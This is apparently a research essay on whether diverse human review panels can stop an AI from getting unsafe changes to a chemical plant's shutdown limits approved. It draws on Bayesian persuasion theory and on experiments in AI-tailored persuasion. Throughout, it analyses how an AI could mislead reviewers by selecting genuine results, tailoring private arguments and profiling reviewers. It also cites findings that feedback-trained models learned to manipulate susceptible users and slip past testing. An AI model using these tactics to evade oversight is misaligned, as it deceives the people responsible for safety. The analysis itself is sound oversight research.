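The AI's decision to attack is a common cause of reviewer failures. Unlike the common cause in the beta-factor model, which makes every reviewer fail, it only makes each one more likely to fail. Each extra reviewer therefore still helps, but it only halves the risk from an attack, while it cuts the risk from honest errors by a factor of fifty.

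If a plant ran a trial that tested two reviewers only on honest errors, it would find that each misses 2% and that their misses are uncorrelated. It would then expect both to fail on 0.04% of bad proposals. That estimate would be accurate for honest errors, but the true figure is about seven times higher once attacks are counted.

Tailoring makes an attack more likely to win over both reviewers. If the AI had to send the engineer and the lawyer the same text, it would win both approvals in 6% of its attacks instead of 25%. Overall, both reviewers would fail about 0.10% of the time instead of 0.29%.

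### Persuading someone who reasons perfectly

The model so far assumes acceptance probabilities without explaining why reviewers accept bad arguments. Careful reviewers who know that the AI wants approval might protect themselves by discounting what it tells them. Economists have studied whether this works in the theory of Bayesian persuasion, where a "sender" tries to influence "receivers" who update their beliefs correctly using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

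*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) starts with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, and must report the full result truthfully.

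With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. It points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and knows exactly how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

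The prosecutor can't win convictions in more than 60% of cases. The judge's belief in the defendant's guilt may rise or fall with the evidence, but it must average 30%, where it started. She convicts only when her belief is at least 50%, so she can convict in at most 30/50, or 60%, of cases. At that rate, her verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without listening.

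An AI that chooses which simulations to run on the reactor is in a similar position to the prosecutor. It can mislead a perfectly rational engineer without faking any results, so knowing its motives doesn't fully protect the engineer. The theory does limit how successful the AI can be, whereas the fixed acceptance probabilities in the two-reviewer model don't.

### An election that only private messages can win

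A sender with several receivers may have to use public signals, which everyone sees (a common argument), or may be able to send each receiver a private one (a separate argument). In *Private Bayesian persuasion*, Arieli and Babichenko (2019) worked out the sender's best private signals for a group whose members each decide whether to adopt a product. In the simplest version of their model, each member cares only about their own choice and the facts.

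Private signals can be far more powerful than public ones. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (Castiglioni and Gatti, 2020) gives an example with seven voters and two candidates. The sender wants one candidate to win, which takes at least four votes. The world is equally likely to be in state A, B or C, and only the sender learns which. The table shows how much each voter gains or loses by choosing the sender's candidate over the rival.

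| Voters | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +1/2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | −1 | +1/2 | −1 |
| 5 and 6 | −1 | −1 | +1/2 |
| 7 | +1/2 | +1/2 | +1/2 |

If the voters knew the state, the candidate would always lose by three votes to four. The sender can make the candidate win every time by using private signals. In each state, it recommends the candidate to the three voters who would benefit and to one of the other four, chosen at random.

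Voter 1 receives this recommendation every time in state A and a quarter of the time in each of states B and C. After receiving it, voter 1 should therefore think that A has probability 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The expected gain from following it is 2/3 × 1/2 − 1/3 × 1 = 0. In the model, indifferent people do what the sender wants, so voter 1 follows the recommendation. The same calculation applies to voters 2 to 6, and voter 7 supports the candidate anyway. The sender wins by misleading exactly one voter each time.

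No public signal can win this election. After a public signal, everyone holds the same belief about the state. Voters 1 and 2 support the candidate only if they think A has a probability of at least 2/3. Voters 3 and 4 need B to be at least that likely, and voters 5 and 6 need the same of C. Two states can't both have a probability of 2/3, so the sender can win over at most one pair, which together with voter 7 makes three votes, too few to win.

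How much a persuader gains from separate arguments depends on the pay-offs. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) describes a three-voter election that the sender can always win with a public signal. There are three possible states, and each voter likes the sender's candidate in a different one and slightly dislikes the rival in all of them. The sender publicly rules out one of the two false states, which leaves two voters thinking there is an even chance that the candidate suits them. Both therefore prefer the candidate, which gives the sender a majority.

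Private signals can also be easier to plan. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that a computer can efficiently find the best private scheme when a candidate needs a set number of votes. No efficient method can guarantee even a rough approximation to the best public scheme, unless the conjecture in computer science that P and NP differ is false. This helps a persuader who is targeting an electorate, but it hardly matters for a panel of three.

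### When everyone must approve

The seven voters decide by majority, whereas the plant requires every reviewer to approve. Suppose the pay-offs stay the same but the candidate needs all seven votes. The sender could recommend the candidate to everyone a quarter of the time and otherwise only to the three voters who benefit. Voter 1 would still always receive the recommendation in A and receive it a quarter of the time in B and C, and would still follow it. The candidate would win 25% of the time, but would still never win with public signals.

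The sender achieves this by misleading four people at once. If it misled each of them independently a quarter of the time, it would win over all four only once in 256 attempts. Arieli and Babichenko show more generally that when an adopter is worth more to the sender the more others have already adopted, the best private scheme makes the favourable recommendations coincide as much as possible. Under the plant's rule, two approvals are worth nothing without the third, so a persuader benefits from making wrongful approvals coincide.

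A more careful voter 1 would notice that, because all seven votes are required, their choice matters only if the other six also vote for the candidate. That happens only when the sender has recommended the candidate to everyone, which it does equally often in all three states. State A then has a probability of only 1/3, so voter 1 should refuse. If voters 1 to 6 all reason this way, the sender does no better with private signals than with public ones.

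Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, prove this in general for a closely related model. One of their examples is an industry representative who needs approval from several regulators, each concerned with a different aspect of the project. Each regulator cares about whether the project goes ahead, not just about their own vote. When approval must be unanimous, the persuader can achieve as much with public recommendations as with private ones. If fewer approvals are enough, private recommendations can make approval certain.

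They show that when all the regulators care about the same fact, the sender does as well as if it faced the strictest one alone. To apply this to the plant, suppose 30% of proposals are safe, and the strictest reviewer approves only if at least 90% sure of safety. The AI can then get approval for every safe proposal and about 4.8% of unsafe ones. Adding two or even twenty reviewers who need to be only 50% sure would not change this.

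Uncorrelated errors don't help here either. Bardhi and Guo show that under unanimity the sender loses nothing if it has to draw each reviewer's recommendation independently, as long as it can take all the facts into account. In the plant example, it could independently recommend approval of an unsafe proposal to each of the three reviewers 36% of the time, and all three would approve 4.8% of the time. The reviewers' errors on unsafe proposals would be uncorrelated, but together they would do no better than the strictest reviewer would have done alone.

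However, in Bardhi and Guo's model, when reviewers care about different things, requiring the sender to give each of them evidence only about their own area never helps the sender and may hurt it. The sender's best strategy may even be to tell the strictest reviewers the whole truth about their own areas, because their approval then reassures the more lenient ones. At the plant, an AI using this strategy would be completely honest with the engineer about the chemistry so that the manager relies on the engineer's signature. The engineer would still refuse proposals with bad chemistry, but the manager might approve some that the night shift can't handle.

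These results seem to contradict the two-reviewer model, in which separate arguments made the persuader six times as successful under the same approval rule, but the reviewers in the two models reason differently. The engineer and the lawyer respond only to the argument in front of them, while Bardhi and Guo's regulators know the sender's whole policy, including what it might be recommending to the others, and work out what everyone's approval would imply. Under a unanimity rule, a persuader gains from separate arguments when reviewers don't or can't make that inference.

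Real reviewers probably fall well short of that standard. To reason like voter 1, the lawyer would need to know what the AI tends to tell engineers about unsafe proposals, but those conversations are private. Many people would conclude the opposite and treat the engineer's approval as reassurance. A lawyer may also care more about defending their own signature than about whether the change goes ahead. That is closer to Arieli and Babichenko's assumption that people care only about their own choice. The two-reviewer model is therefore the better guide to an ordinary panel, though its numbers are invented.

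Separate messages also help a persuader less when everyone wants the same thing. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023) models a firm that sells a product of uncertain quality in several markets and profits more from each sale the more it sells elsewhere. It shows that if the markets matter equally to the firm, public signals can work as well for it as private ones. The seven-voter election is so different because good news for one pair of voters is bad news for the others.

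### Commitment, shared beliefs and known preferences

The theory assumes that the sender commits to a rule for what it will reveal before it learns the facts, and that the receivers know the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption for prosecutors, because US law requires them to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and for medical researchers, because they must register a trial before enrolling patients. An AI that chats with a lawyer about a permit has made no such commitment. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumption unrealistic for open conversation.

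The language model instead describes its own honesty during the conversation. For example, a car seller might tell a buyer to assume that the seller would lie about a bad car 80% of the time. The buyer can then calculate how strongly a favourable description suggests that the car is good. In one comparison, a model using a version of this method with explicit calculations persuaded other language models 98% of the time, compared with 58% for a simple conversational approach. But the seller isn't bound by the stated rate, and the buyer has no way to check it.

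A sender who faces rational receivers can't gain by giving up commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication does better in their setting, so the prosecutor's 60% is an upper limit. A sender without commitment may still reach that limit. Arieli and Stewart consider a sender who privately runs experiments and then chooses which verifiable results to disclose to a receiver who doesn't know how many experiments the sender could run (*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, 2025). Under general conditions, this sender does as well as with full commitment. An AI is in much the same position if it runs many reactor simulations and shows the engineer a selection of genuine results.

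The upper limit doesn't apply if the reviewers aren't rational. A judge who believed everything the prosecutor told her would convict all the defendants. Similarly, an engineer who never suspects that the AI has left out the bad simulations may approve far more than the theory allows.

Another assumption is that the sender and receiver start with the same beliefs. If the judge thought only 25% of defendants were guilty, the prosecutor's investigation would leave her 44% sure of guilt, and the conviction rate would fall from 60% to zero. This happens because the best scheme leaves a judge who shares the prosecutor's beliefs exactly on the borderline between convicting and acquitting. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a related problem, in which the judge knows how common guilt is and the prosecutor doesn't.

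A cautious persuader can avoid most of this loss. If the prosecutor allowed for the judge's doubts by designing an investigation that implicated a third of innocent defendants instead of three sevenths, she would convict about 53% of all defendants. Uncertainty about a reviewer's beliefs makes a persuader less ambitious but does little to prevent persuasion.

The sender must also know what the receivers want. Robertson extends the courtroom example to a judge who especially dislikes convicting the innocent, and shows that the prosecutor's strategy depends on knowing exactly how strong that dislike is. The seven-voter scheme is just as fragile. If voters 1 to 6 each lost 1.1 instead of 1 from a bad outcome, all six would ignore the recommendation. Again, though, a sender who knew the new figure could mislead them slightly less often and still win about 91% of the time.

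A persuader might try to learn a reviewer's preferences by asking. *Persuasion Of A Privately Informed Receiver* (2016) examines a sender who does this with one rational receiver choosing between two actions. In the linear settings the paper covers, the sender gains nothing by adapting the evidence to the answer instead of using a single test for every type of receiver, because the receiver can choose what to report. That protection is absent when an AI learns what a reviewer cares about from old emails or past decisions. The persuader also has to keep private messages from leaking. Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024) show in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* that one leaked message can ruin an otherwise optimal scheme.

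## How much does tailoring add to an AI's persuasion in experiments?

Experiments with language models can help show whether people's responses to the same argument differ enough to make tailoring a serious threat. However, most of these experiments involve members of the public discussing politics rather than engineers reviewing a reactor.

To isolate what tailoring adds, an experiment has to compare the same AI with and without information about the person it is trying to persuade. Many well-known results on AI persuasion instead compare an AI with a human, and the two comparisons are easily confused. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared an AI with a human, and the AI tailored its arguments in only one of them.

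### Experiments that found a gain

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

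The most commonly quoted result is an 81.2% increase in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it combines the effect of tailoring with GPT-4's general debating skill. GPT-4 without the data also raised the odds by 21.9% compared with a human, though the interval of −16.2% to 77.3% includes zero.

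Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so tailoring raised the odds by roughly 49%. Salvi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for this comparison, which implies an interval from about 2% to about 117%. Tailoring probably helped in this experiment, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. GPT-4 took part in only 300 of the 600 debates and had personal data in half of those. Human opponents did no better with the same data than without it.

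Two papers from 2024 found that tailoring made written messages more persuasive. In *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale*, Teeny, Matz and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with a total of 1,788 participants. ChatGPT wrote messages, including product advertisements and political appeals about the climate, to suit people's personality traits, political ideology or moral values. A single short prompt naming the trait was enough to produce these messages, and they had significantly more influence than untailored ones. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative AI*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) also found that political advertisements were more persuasive when matched to personality. The gains in both papers were unlikely to be due to chance, but they may still have been small.

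### Experiments that found little or no gain

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run in the United States in May 2024, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on the role of teachers' political views in schools (1,819 people). Some participants read a generic message from GPT-4 that argued against their position. Others read a message that GPT-4 had tailored to the traits and beliefs they reported at the start of the survey. Two other groups had a six-turn conversation with the model.

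All four approaches changed people's attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average. Argyle and colleagues found no significant gain from tailoring, and report that their design could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more. That is a rather coarse test, because a 2-point gain would be at least half of the effect. Their result rules out a large benefit from tailoring, but not a small one. They also cite an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), who found little gain when a language model tailored political messages to individual readers.

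The most realistic test took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone who finds a reply convincing can award it a "delta". In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract, University of Zurich researchers describe using semi-automated accounts to post AI-written replies there between November 2024 and March 2025. For some posts, another language model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments.

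The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the people on the forum hadn't agreed to take part and didn't know that they were arguing with an AI or that it had profiled them. This was a serious breach of research ethics. The study remains unpublished, so its numbers deserve less trust than those of the other experiments.

The tailored replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time (95% interval 13% to 25%) and the generic ones 16.8% of the time (12% to 23%). Only 478 of the 1,061 posts remained in the analysis, because the researchers discarded posts that had since been deleted. If those 478 were split about evenly among the study's three conditions, a rough interval for the difference runs from 7 points in favour of the generic replies to 9 points in favour of the tailored ones. A gain of 9 points would be more than half of the generic success rate, so this experiment is very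 weak evidence for or against an effect of tailoring.

### How tailoring compares with other ways to persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most precise estimate. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group rated the same statements without a persuasive conversation.

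The researchers tried three methods of tailoring. The simplest gave the model the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it. Another trained the model further on past conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts, such as age, gender and party. The last used a second model, called a reward model, to predict from all of this information how persuasive each possible reply would be.

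Taken together, these methods added 0.43 points to the 8.5-point effect found without tailoring, a relative gain of about 5%. The gain was similar across methods and experiments and never exceeded 1 point. The table compares it with other changes the same researchers tested, with 95% intervals where they reported any.

| Change to the AI | Points moved without it | Points added | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
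| Tailoring, all methods together | 8.5 | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) | 5% |
| Reward model picks each reply, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 | 32% |
| Reward model picks each reply, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 | 6% |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | 27% |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) | 15% |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message | 6.9 | 3.60 | 52% |

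Post-training, the adjustments developers make after a model's main training, could matter more than most of these. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, about eight times the gain from tailoring.

Much of the difference in persuasion between conditions was associated with how many checkable claims the AI made. The later version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 otherwise. On average, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38), so tailoring added about as much as one and a half extra claims. This is a comparison between prompting strategies, and adding a claim to a given conversation might not have the same effect. GPT-4o's claims were also less accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, with 62% accurate compared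 with 78% under other instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that an AI with the best combination of model, instructions, training and tailoring would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would move people who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. An AI can therefore be very persuasive even if tailoring contributes little to the effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their small estimate as evidence that, on political questions, people respond to the same message in much the same way. In the two-reviewer model, this is closer to acceptance rates of 0.30 and 0.25 than to 0.6 and 0.1.

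### What a wrong guess costs

An AI that has to guess who it is talking to will sometimes send people an argument meant for someone else. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured how much this weakens persuasion in two experiments with 658 and 642 people from the US. Each person saw six fundraising posts, each for a different real cancer charity, and could keep a ten-cent bonus or share it among the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half.

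The researchers divided participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Two of the six posts were tailored to the participant's own group, two were generic, and two were tailored to the opposite group. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see two posts meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

Participants rated each post's persuasiveness from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, they gave GPT-4.5's generic posts an average of 4.94 (4.74 to 5.14), its tailored posts 4.93 (4.73 to 5.13) and its mismatched posts 4.55 (4.35 to 4.75). In the first experiment, mismatched AI posts were rated 0.34 standard deviations below generic ones (0.24 to 0.46), and tailored and generic posts did not clearly differ. Judging by the ratings alone, having the right profile did not make GPT-4.5 more persuasive, and having the wrong one made it less so.

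The results for donations were different. In the second experiment, tailored posts raised an average of 13.7% of the bonus, generic ones 11.1% and mismatched ones 11.0%. The difference between tailored and generic posts was 0.12 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.21). These figures combine posts by people and by GPT-4.5. In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and mismatched posts raised less than tailored ones.

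A persuader seeking high ratings should never tailor, because a correct guess doesn't raise ratings and a wrong one lowers them by 0.39 points. A persuader seeking donations would benefit from tailoring even if it guessed right only 4% of the time, because a correct guess raises donations by 2.6 percentage points and a wrong one lowers them by 0.1. The differences are too noisy to take that 4% literally. Still, approving a proposal is an action, like donating, so the donations may be the better guide to what a persuader risks by guessing.

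The mismatches were also extreme, with as many of the four characteristics wrong as possible. A persuader that got a reviewer's age wrong but their politics right would presumably lose less persuasiveness. On the other hand, a lawyer who received a page of reaction kinetics might wonder who it was meant for, a risk the persuader doesn't face with a reader of charity posts.

People's ratings of the human-written posts hardly changed when the posts were mismatched. This may be because GPT-4.5 used the profiles more heavily than the human writers did, which would make its mistakes easier to notice.

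### Why the results differ

*The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, proposes classifying these studies by what personal information they use, how complex their tailoring is and how they deliver the message. The experiments differ widely in all three, but how much tailoring adds seems to depend at least as much on the strength of the generic argument.

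In Salvi and colleagues' debates, participants tended to become more attached to the side they had to argue for, except when they faced GPT-4 with personal data. Generic GPT-4 was therefore a weak opponent, which left plenty of room for improvement. It also had to make its case in one or two sentences at each stage. In the UK experiments, generic conversations moved people by 8.5 points, and tailoring added only a twentieth of that. If an argument is already good, knowing the listener's age and politics may not make it much better.

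Sample size probably explains some of the disagreement too. A small experiment can detect only a large effect, so any significant gain it finds is likely to be an overestimate. The UK experiments were large enough to detect an effect of less than half a point. Argyle and colleagues would almost certainly have missed an effect that small, so their finding of no significant gain is compatible with a gain of 0.43 points.

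Giving a model more personal information doesn't clearly make it more persuasive. In the UK experiments, the method that used only a person's rating and explanation of their views produced a small gain, and the methods that added nine further facts about the person produced similarly small gains.

The difference between messages and conversations matters more for reviewers. In a message, an AI without personal data gives everyone the same argument. In a conversation, it can answer each person's objections, so even the "generic" version adapts to the individual. Comparing a tailored conversation with a generic one therefore measures only the effect of having personal data in advance. It leaves out adaptation during the conversation, as when the chemical plant's engineer objects to a simulation and the AI produces another.

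Adapting to what someone says during a conversation may add more persuasion than having information about them in advance. In the UK experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than a 200-word message did, and one with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points more. Some of this extra effect must come from the amount of material in a nine-minute conversation, so 3.60 points is more like an upper limit on the effect of adapting. Adding the 0.43 points from advance information would put the total gain from tailoring between about half a point and four points. However, Argyle and colleagues found that conversations did little better than single messages, which suggests a figure nearer the bottom of that range.

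None of these experiments tailored arguments to people's professions. An engineer and a lawyer judging a reactor's shutdown limit may differ much more in their response to the same argument than two voters discussing immigration. Almost everyone can follow an argument about immigration, but the engineer can follow a simulation that the lawyer can't. The small effects among voters are therefore weak evidence that tailoring would have a small effect on a panel of reviewers from different professions.

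The models are also old. Even Caffier and colleagues, who published in 2026, used GPT-4.5. A newer model might tailor its arguments better, but it would probably also write better generic ones, so the gap between tailored and generic arguments could grow or shrink.

### How a persuader could learn about a reviewer

Knowing a reviewer's age and politics is probably less useful to a persuader than knowing which kinds of evidence the reviewer can check, which objections they tend to raise and how sure they need to be before they approve. An AI that works alongside the reviewers has several ways to learn these things.

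The easiest way to profile a reviewer is to use what they have already written. The Zurich researchers needed only a language model and 100 posts or comments to build a profile. At the plant, the AI might have access to years of emails, meeting notes and earlier reviews, and if it remembered past conversations, it could recall what persuaded someone last time. This material would show how a reviewer thinks about reactors, which is more useful than anything a stranger could infer from their Reddit posts.

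Other clues appear only during a conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen. In two, the chatbot received the measurements after every turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it received neither. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

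While the sensing was secret, people rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale (0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards its position (0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

These effects are large, but it isn't clear that the body signals caused them. In this experiment the chatbot always received the signals and the instructions together, so the instructions alone might have produced much of the effect. In a preliminary test, judges noticed the chatbot adapting to emotion in 251 of 252 judgments when it had both, in 38 when it had only the instructions and in 7 when it had only the signals. The chatbot needed both to adapt noticeably, but nobody tested whether it needed both to persuade. It also asked fewer questions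 when it had the signals. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% otherwise. A more assertive style could have been enough to sway people, and an experiment with 24 people is too small to tell these explanations apart.

After participants learned about the sensing, the chatbot's advantage in the ratings fell to 0.33 points (−0.11 to 0.78), but Wei and colleagues found no clear sign that its advantage in changing opinions fell too. Participants always learned about it at the halfway point, so the researchers can't separate the effect of knowing from the effect of having already had two conversations. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on reviewers' own impressions of how persuasive an AI is. An engineer who knows about the AI's methods and finds it unimpressive might still move towards its position.

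A reviewer's past approvals and refusals would be the most direct way for an AI to learn what persuades that reviewer. The reward model in the UK experiments learned in a similar way from 56,283 conversations, each with a record of how far the person's opinion had moved. No plant lawyer will ever make that many decisions, which leaves open how quickly an AI could learn from one person.

How quickly an AI could learn to tailor its arguments to a lawyer depends on how differently the lawyer responds to different kinds of argument. Suppose the lawyer accepts legal arguments with probability 0.6 and technical ones with probability 0.1. The AI then needs about 13 decisions on each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.25, it needs about 1,250 decisions on each. The AI could therefore learn the differences worth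 exploiting within weeks, while the small ones might take longer than the lawyer's career. The lack of data on any one reviewer would mainly protect a panel against tailoring that would have gained the AI little. An AI could also pool the decisions of many lawyers, which would help it if they tended to respond in the same way.

An AI might learn to tailor its arguments to each reviewer without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Simulated users are probably easier to read than real ones, but a company that trained its AI on how often reviewers accepted the AI's proposals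 would also be rewarding approval.

This result also means that testing may fail to catch such an AI, because a tester who isn't among the susceptible few would see nothing wrong.

### Why points on a scale aren't approvals

A shift in average attitude doesn't determine anyone's probability of accepting, so these results can't be put straight into the two-reviewer model. For example, a shift of 8.5 points doesn't mean an 8.5% chance of winning approval.

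Suppose the plant could choose from a large pool of engineers who have each rated their confidence that the new shutdown limit is safe, from 0 to 100. Their ratings form a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. A generic argument raises every rating by 8.5 points and a tailored one raises it by 8.93, as in the UK experiments. The number of engineers who then approve the change depends on how confident they need to be to approve it.

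| Confidence needed to approve | Approve before any argument | After the generic argument | After the tailored argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30.9% | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 90 | 2.3% | 5.8% | 6.0% |

The same generic argument persuades another 16% of the engineers if they need a confidence of 60, but only another 3.5% if they need 90. Tailoring adds less than one percentage point in either case.

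Very different reactions can also produce the same average. Suppose the generic argument moved 17% of the engineers by 50 points and had no effect on the others. The average shift would still be 8.5 points, but 13.6% of the engineers would reach a confidence of 90, instead of 5.8%. Average shifts don't show how many people move a long way, and safety depends on those few people.

The tasks also differ. Participants in the political experiments gave opinions on questions that often have no agreed answer, and they faced no consequences for changing their minds. A reviewer who approves the unsafe limit gets wrong a fact they could have checked, and the plant may hold them responsible. People paid to find errors may also resist persuasion better than people paid to fill in a survey.

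The deltas on Reddit are the outcome in these experiments that most resembles an approval, because each person either awarded one or didn't. If two reviewers decided independently and approved at the rates people awarded deltas, both would approve 2.8% of the time after generic arguments and 3.2% after tailored ones. But a delta means only that someone has changed their view in some respect, and the posters had invited others to change their views.

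None of these experiments gave each member of a panel a separate argument and counted how often all of them approved. If tailoring made each of three independent reviewers 5% more likely to approve, the chance that all three approve would rise by about 16%. To test this, researchers would need to give flawed proposals to mixed and uniform panels, with a common argument for some panels and separate arguments for others. They would also need to decide whether panel members could talk to one another before voting.

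## Can one argument win over different reviewers without tailoring?

In the largest experiments on tailored political persuasion, tailoring added less than half a point to an effect of 8.5 points. This may be because the same argument works about equally well on everyone. If so, using different kinds of reviewers may not protect a plant, because one good argument will win over the engineer about as easily as the lawyer.

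Reviewer diversity and tailoring both depend on reviewers responding differently to the same argument. The table shows the chance that an engineer and a lawyer both wrongly approve. In both rows, each reviewer's chance of accepting an argument, averaged over the persuader's two arguments, is 35%. In the first row, both arguments work equally well on both reviewers. In the second, each reviewer has a 60% chance of accepting one argument and a 10% chance of accepting the other, as in the earlier engineer-and-lawyer model.

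| | Common argument | Separate arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform response (0.35 and 0.35) | 12.25% | 12.25% |
| Varied response (0.6 and 0.1) | 6% | 36% |

More generally, suppose each reviewer accepts the argument that suits them with probability m + d and the other with probability m − d. A common argument wins over the mixed pair with probability (m + d)(m − d). Separate arguments win with probability (m + d)², and so does a common argument against two engineers. The difference is

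(m + d)² − (m + d)(m − d) = 2d(m + d)

The plant gains this much by replacing one engineer with a lawyer when the persuader has to use a common argument, and loses all of it again once the persuader can tailor. The amount is 30 percentage points with the numbers in the second row, and zero if d = 0. So it is inconsistent to dismiss tailoring because people respond alike and still expect much from a mixed panel. Under uniform response, adding a second reviewer of any kind cuts the persuader's success from 35% to 12.25%.

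### People who disagree but move together

The best-known argument that different people respond similarly to the same information comes from political science. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) uses randomised experiments to argue that when people on opposite sides of politics receive the same information, their views move in the same direction by similar amounts, though they remain far apart. An opinion piece, video advertisement or summary of a scientific finding typically has a small effect, about 5 percentage points. In an earlier manuscript, Coppock (2016) searched 20 experiments for any demographic or political group whose views moved against the information and found none.

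One of the book's experiments tested a newspaper article in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator, argued for a flat income tax of 14.5%. Some participants read the article and others read nothing, and all rated a flat tax from 1 to 7. Coppock and two colleagues ran the experiment on 860 members of the public and 518 policy professionals, such as political staffers, journalists and lawyers.

| Group | Effect on Republicans | Effect on Democrats |
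|---|---|---|
| Public | 1.13 points (standard error 0.20) | 0.54 points (0.15) |
| Policy professionals | 0.52 points (0.25) | 0.29 points (0.20) |

All four groups moved towards the flat tax, although the result for Democratic professionals could easily be due to chance. Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats in both samples. Among the public, the difference between the parties has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.1 points, calculated from the standard errors. Coppock describes the effects as qualitatively similar, which is fair if the question is whether arguments backfire.

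A factor of two would matter for a panel of reviewers. Suppose the engineer accepts one argument with probability 0.30 and the other with probability 0.15, and the lawyer's probabilities are reversed. Showing both reviewers the same argument then wins both approvals 4.5% of the time, while showing each the argument they are more likely to accept wins both 9% of the time. In this model, tailoring multiplies the persuader's success by the ratio between the two acceptance rates. The tax experiment measured shifts on a seven-point scale rather than acceptance rates, so it doesn't show that the ratio for reviewers is two, but "about the same amount" can include a difference of that size.

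Five political scientists raised similar doubts in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023). John Sides asked whether movement is still parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other. Diana Mutz pointed out that some people may already know the information, or that it may concern aspects of a policy that only some of them care about. James Druckman noted that the book doesn't explore how people differ in their ability and motivation to think a message through. Mutz's and Druckman's points apply more strongly to reviewers at a plant than to voters, because the engineer already knows the heat balance and the lawyer doesn't understand it.

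### Testing the best single message

The right test of tailoring compares it with the best single message a persuader could send to everyone. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with political messages. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the researchers randomly divided more than 5,000 people into four groups. One group saw only basic facts. Another saw messages chosen to suit characteristics such as age, gender and party. A third saw a random choice from the same messages, and the last saw the single message that had done best in earlier tests.

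On immigration, targeted messages persuaded people more than the single best message did, so people differed in which message worked best on them. The advantage varied widely between the study's two main policies and was smaller in a second experiment. MIT News reports that choosing messages by one characteristic worked as well as combining several, such as ideology, age and moral values. If reviewers respond like the people in the study, a persuader wouldn't need a detailed profile, and the one characteristic that mattered might well be the reviewer's job, which everybody at the plant knows.

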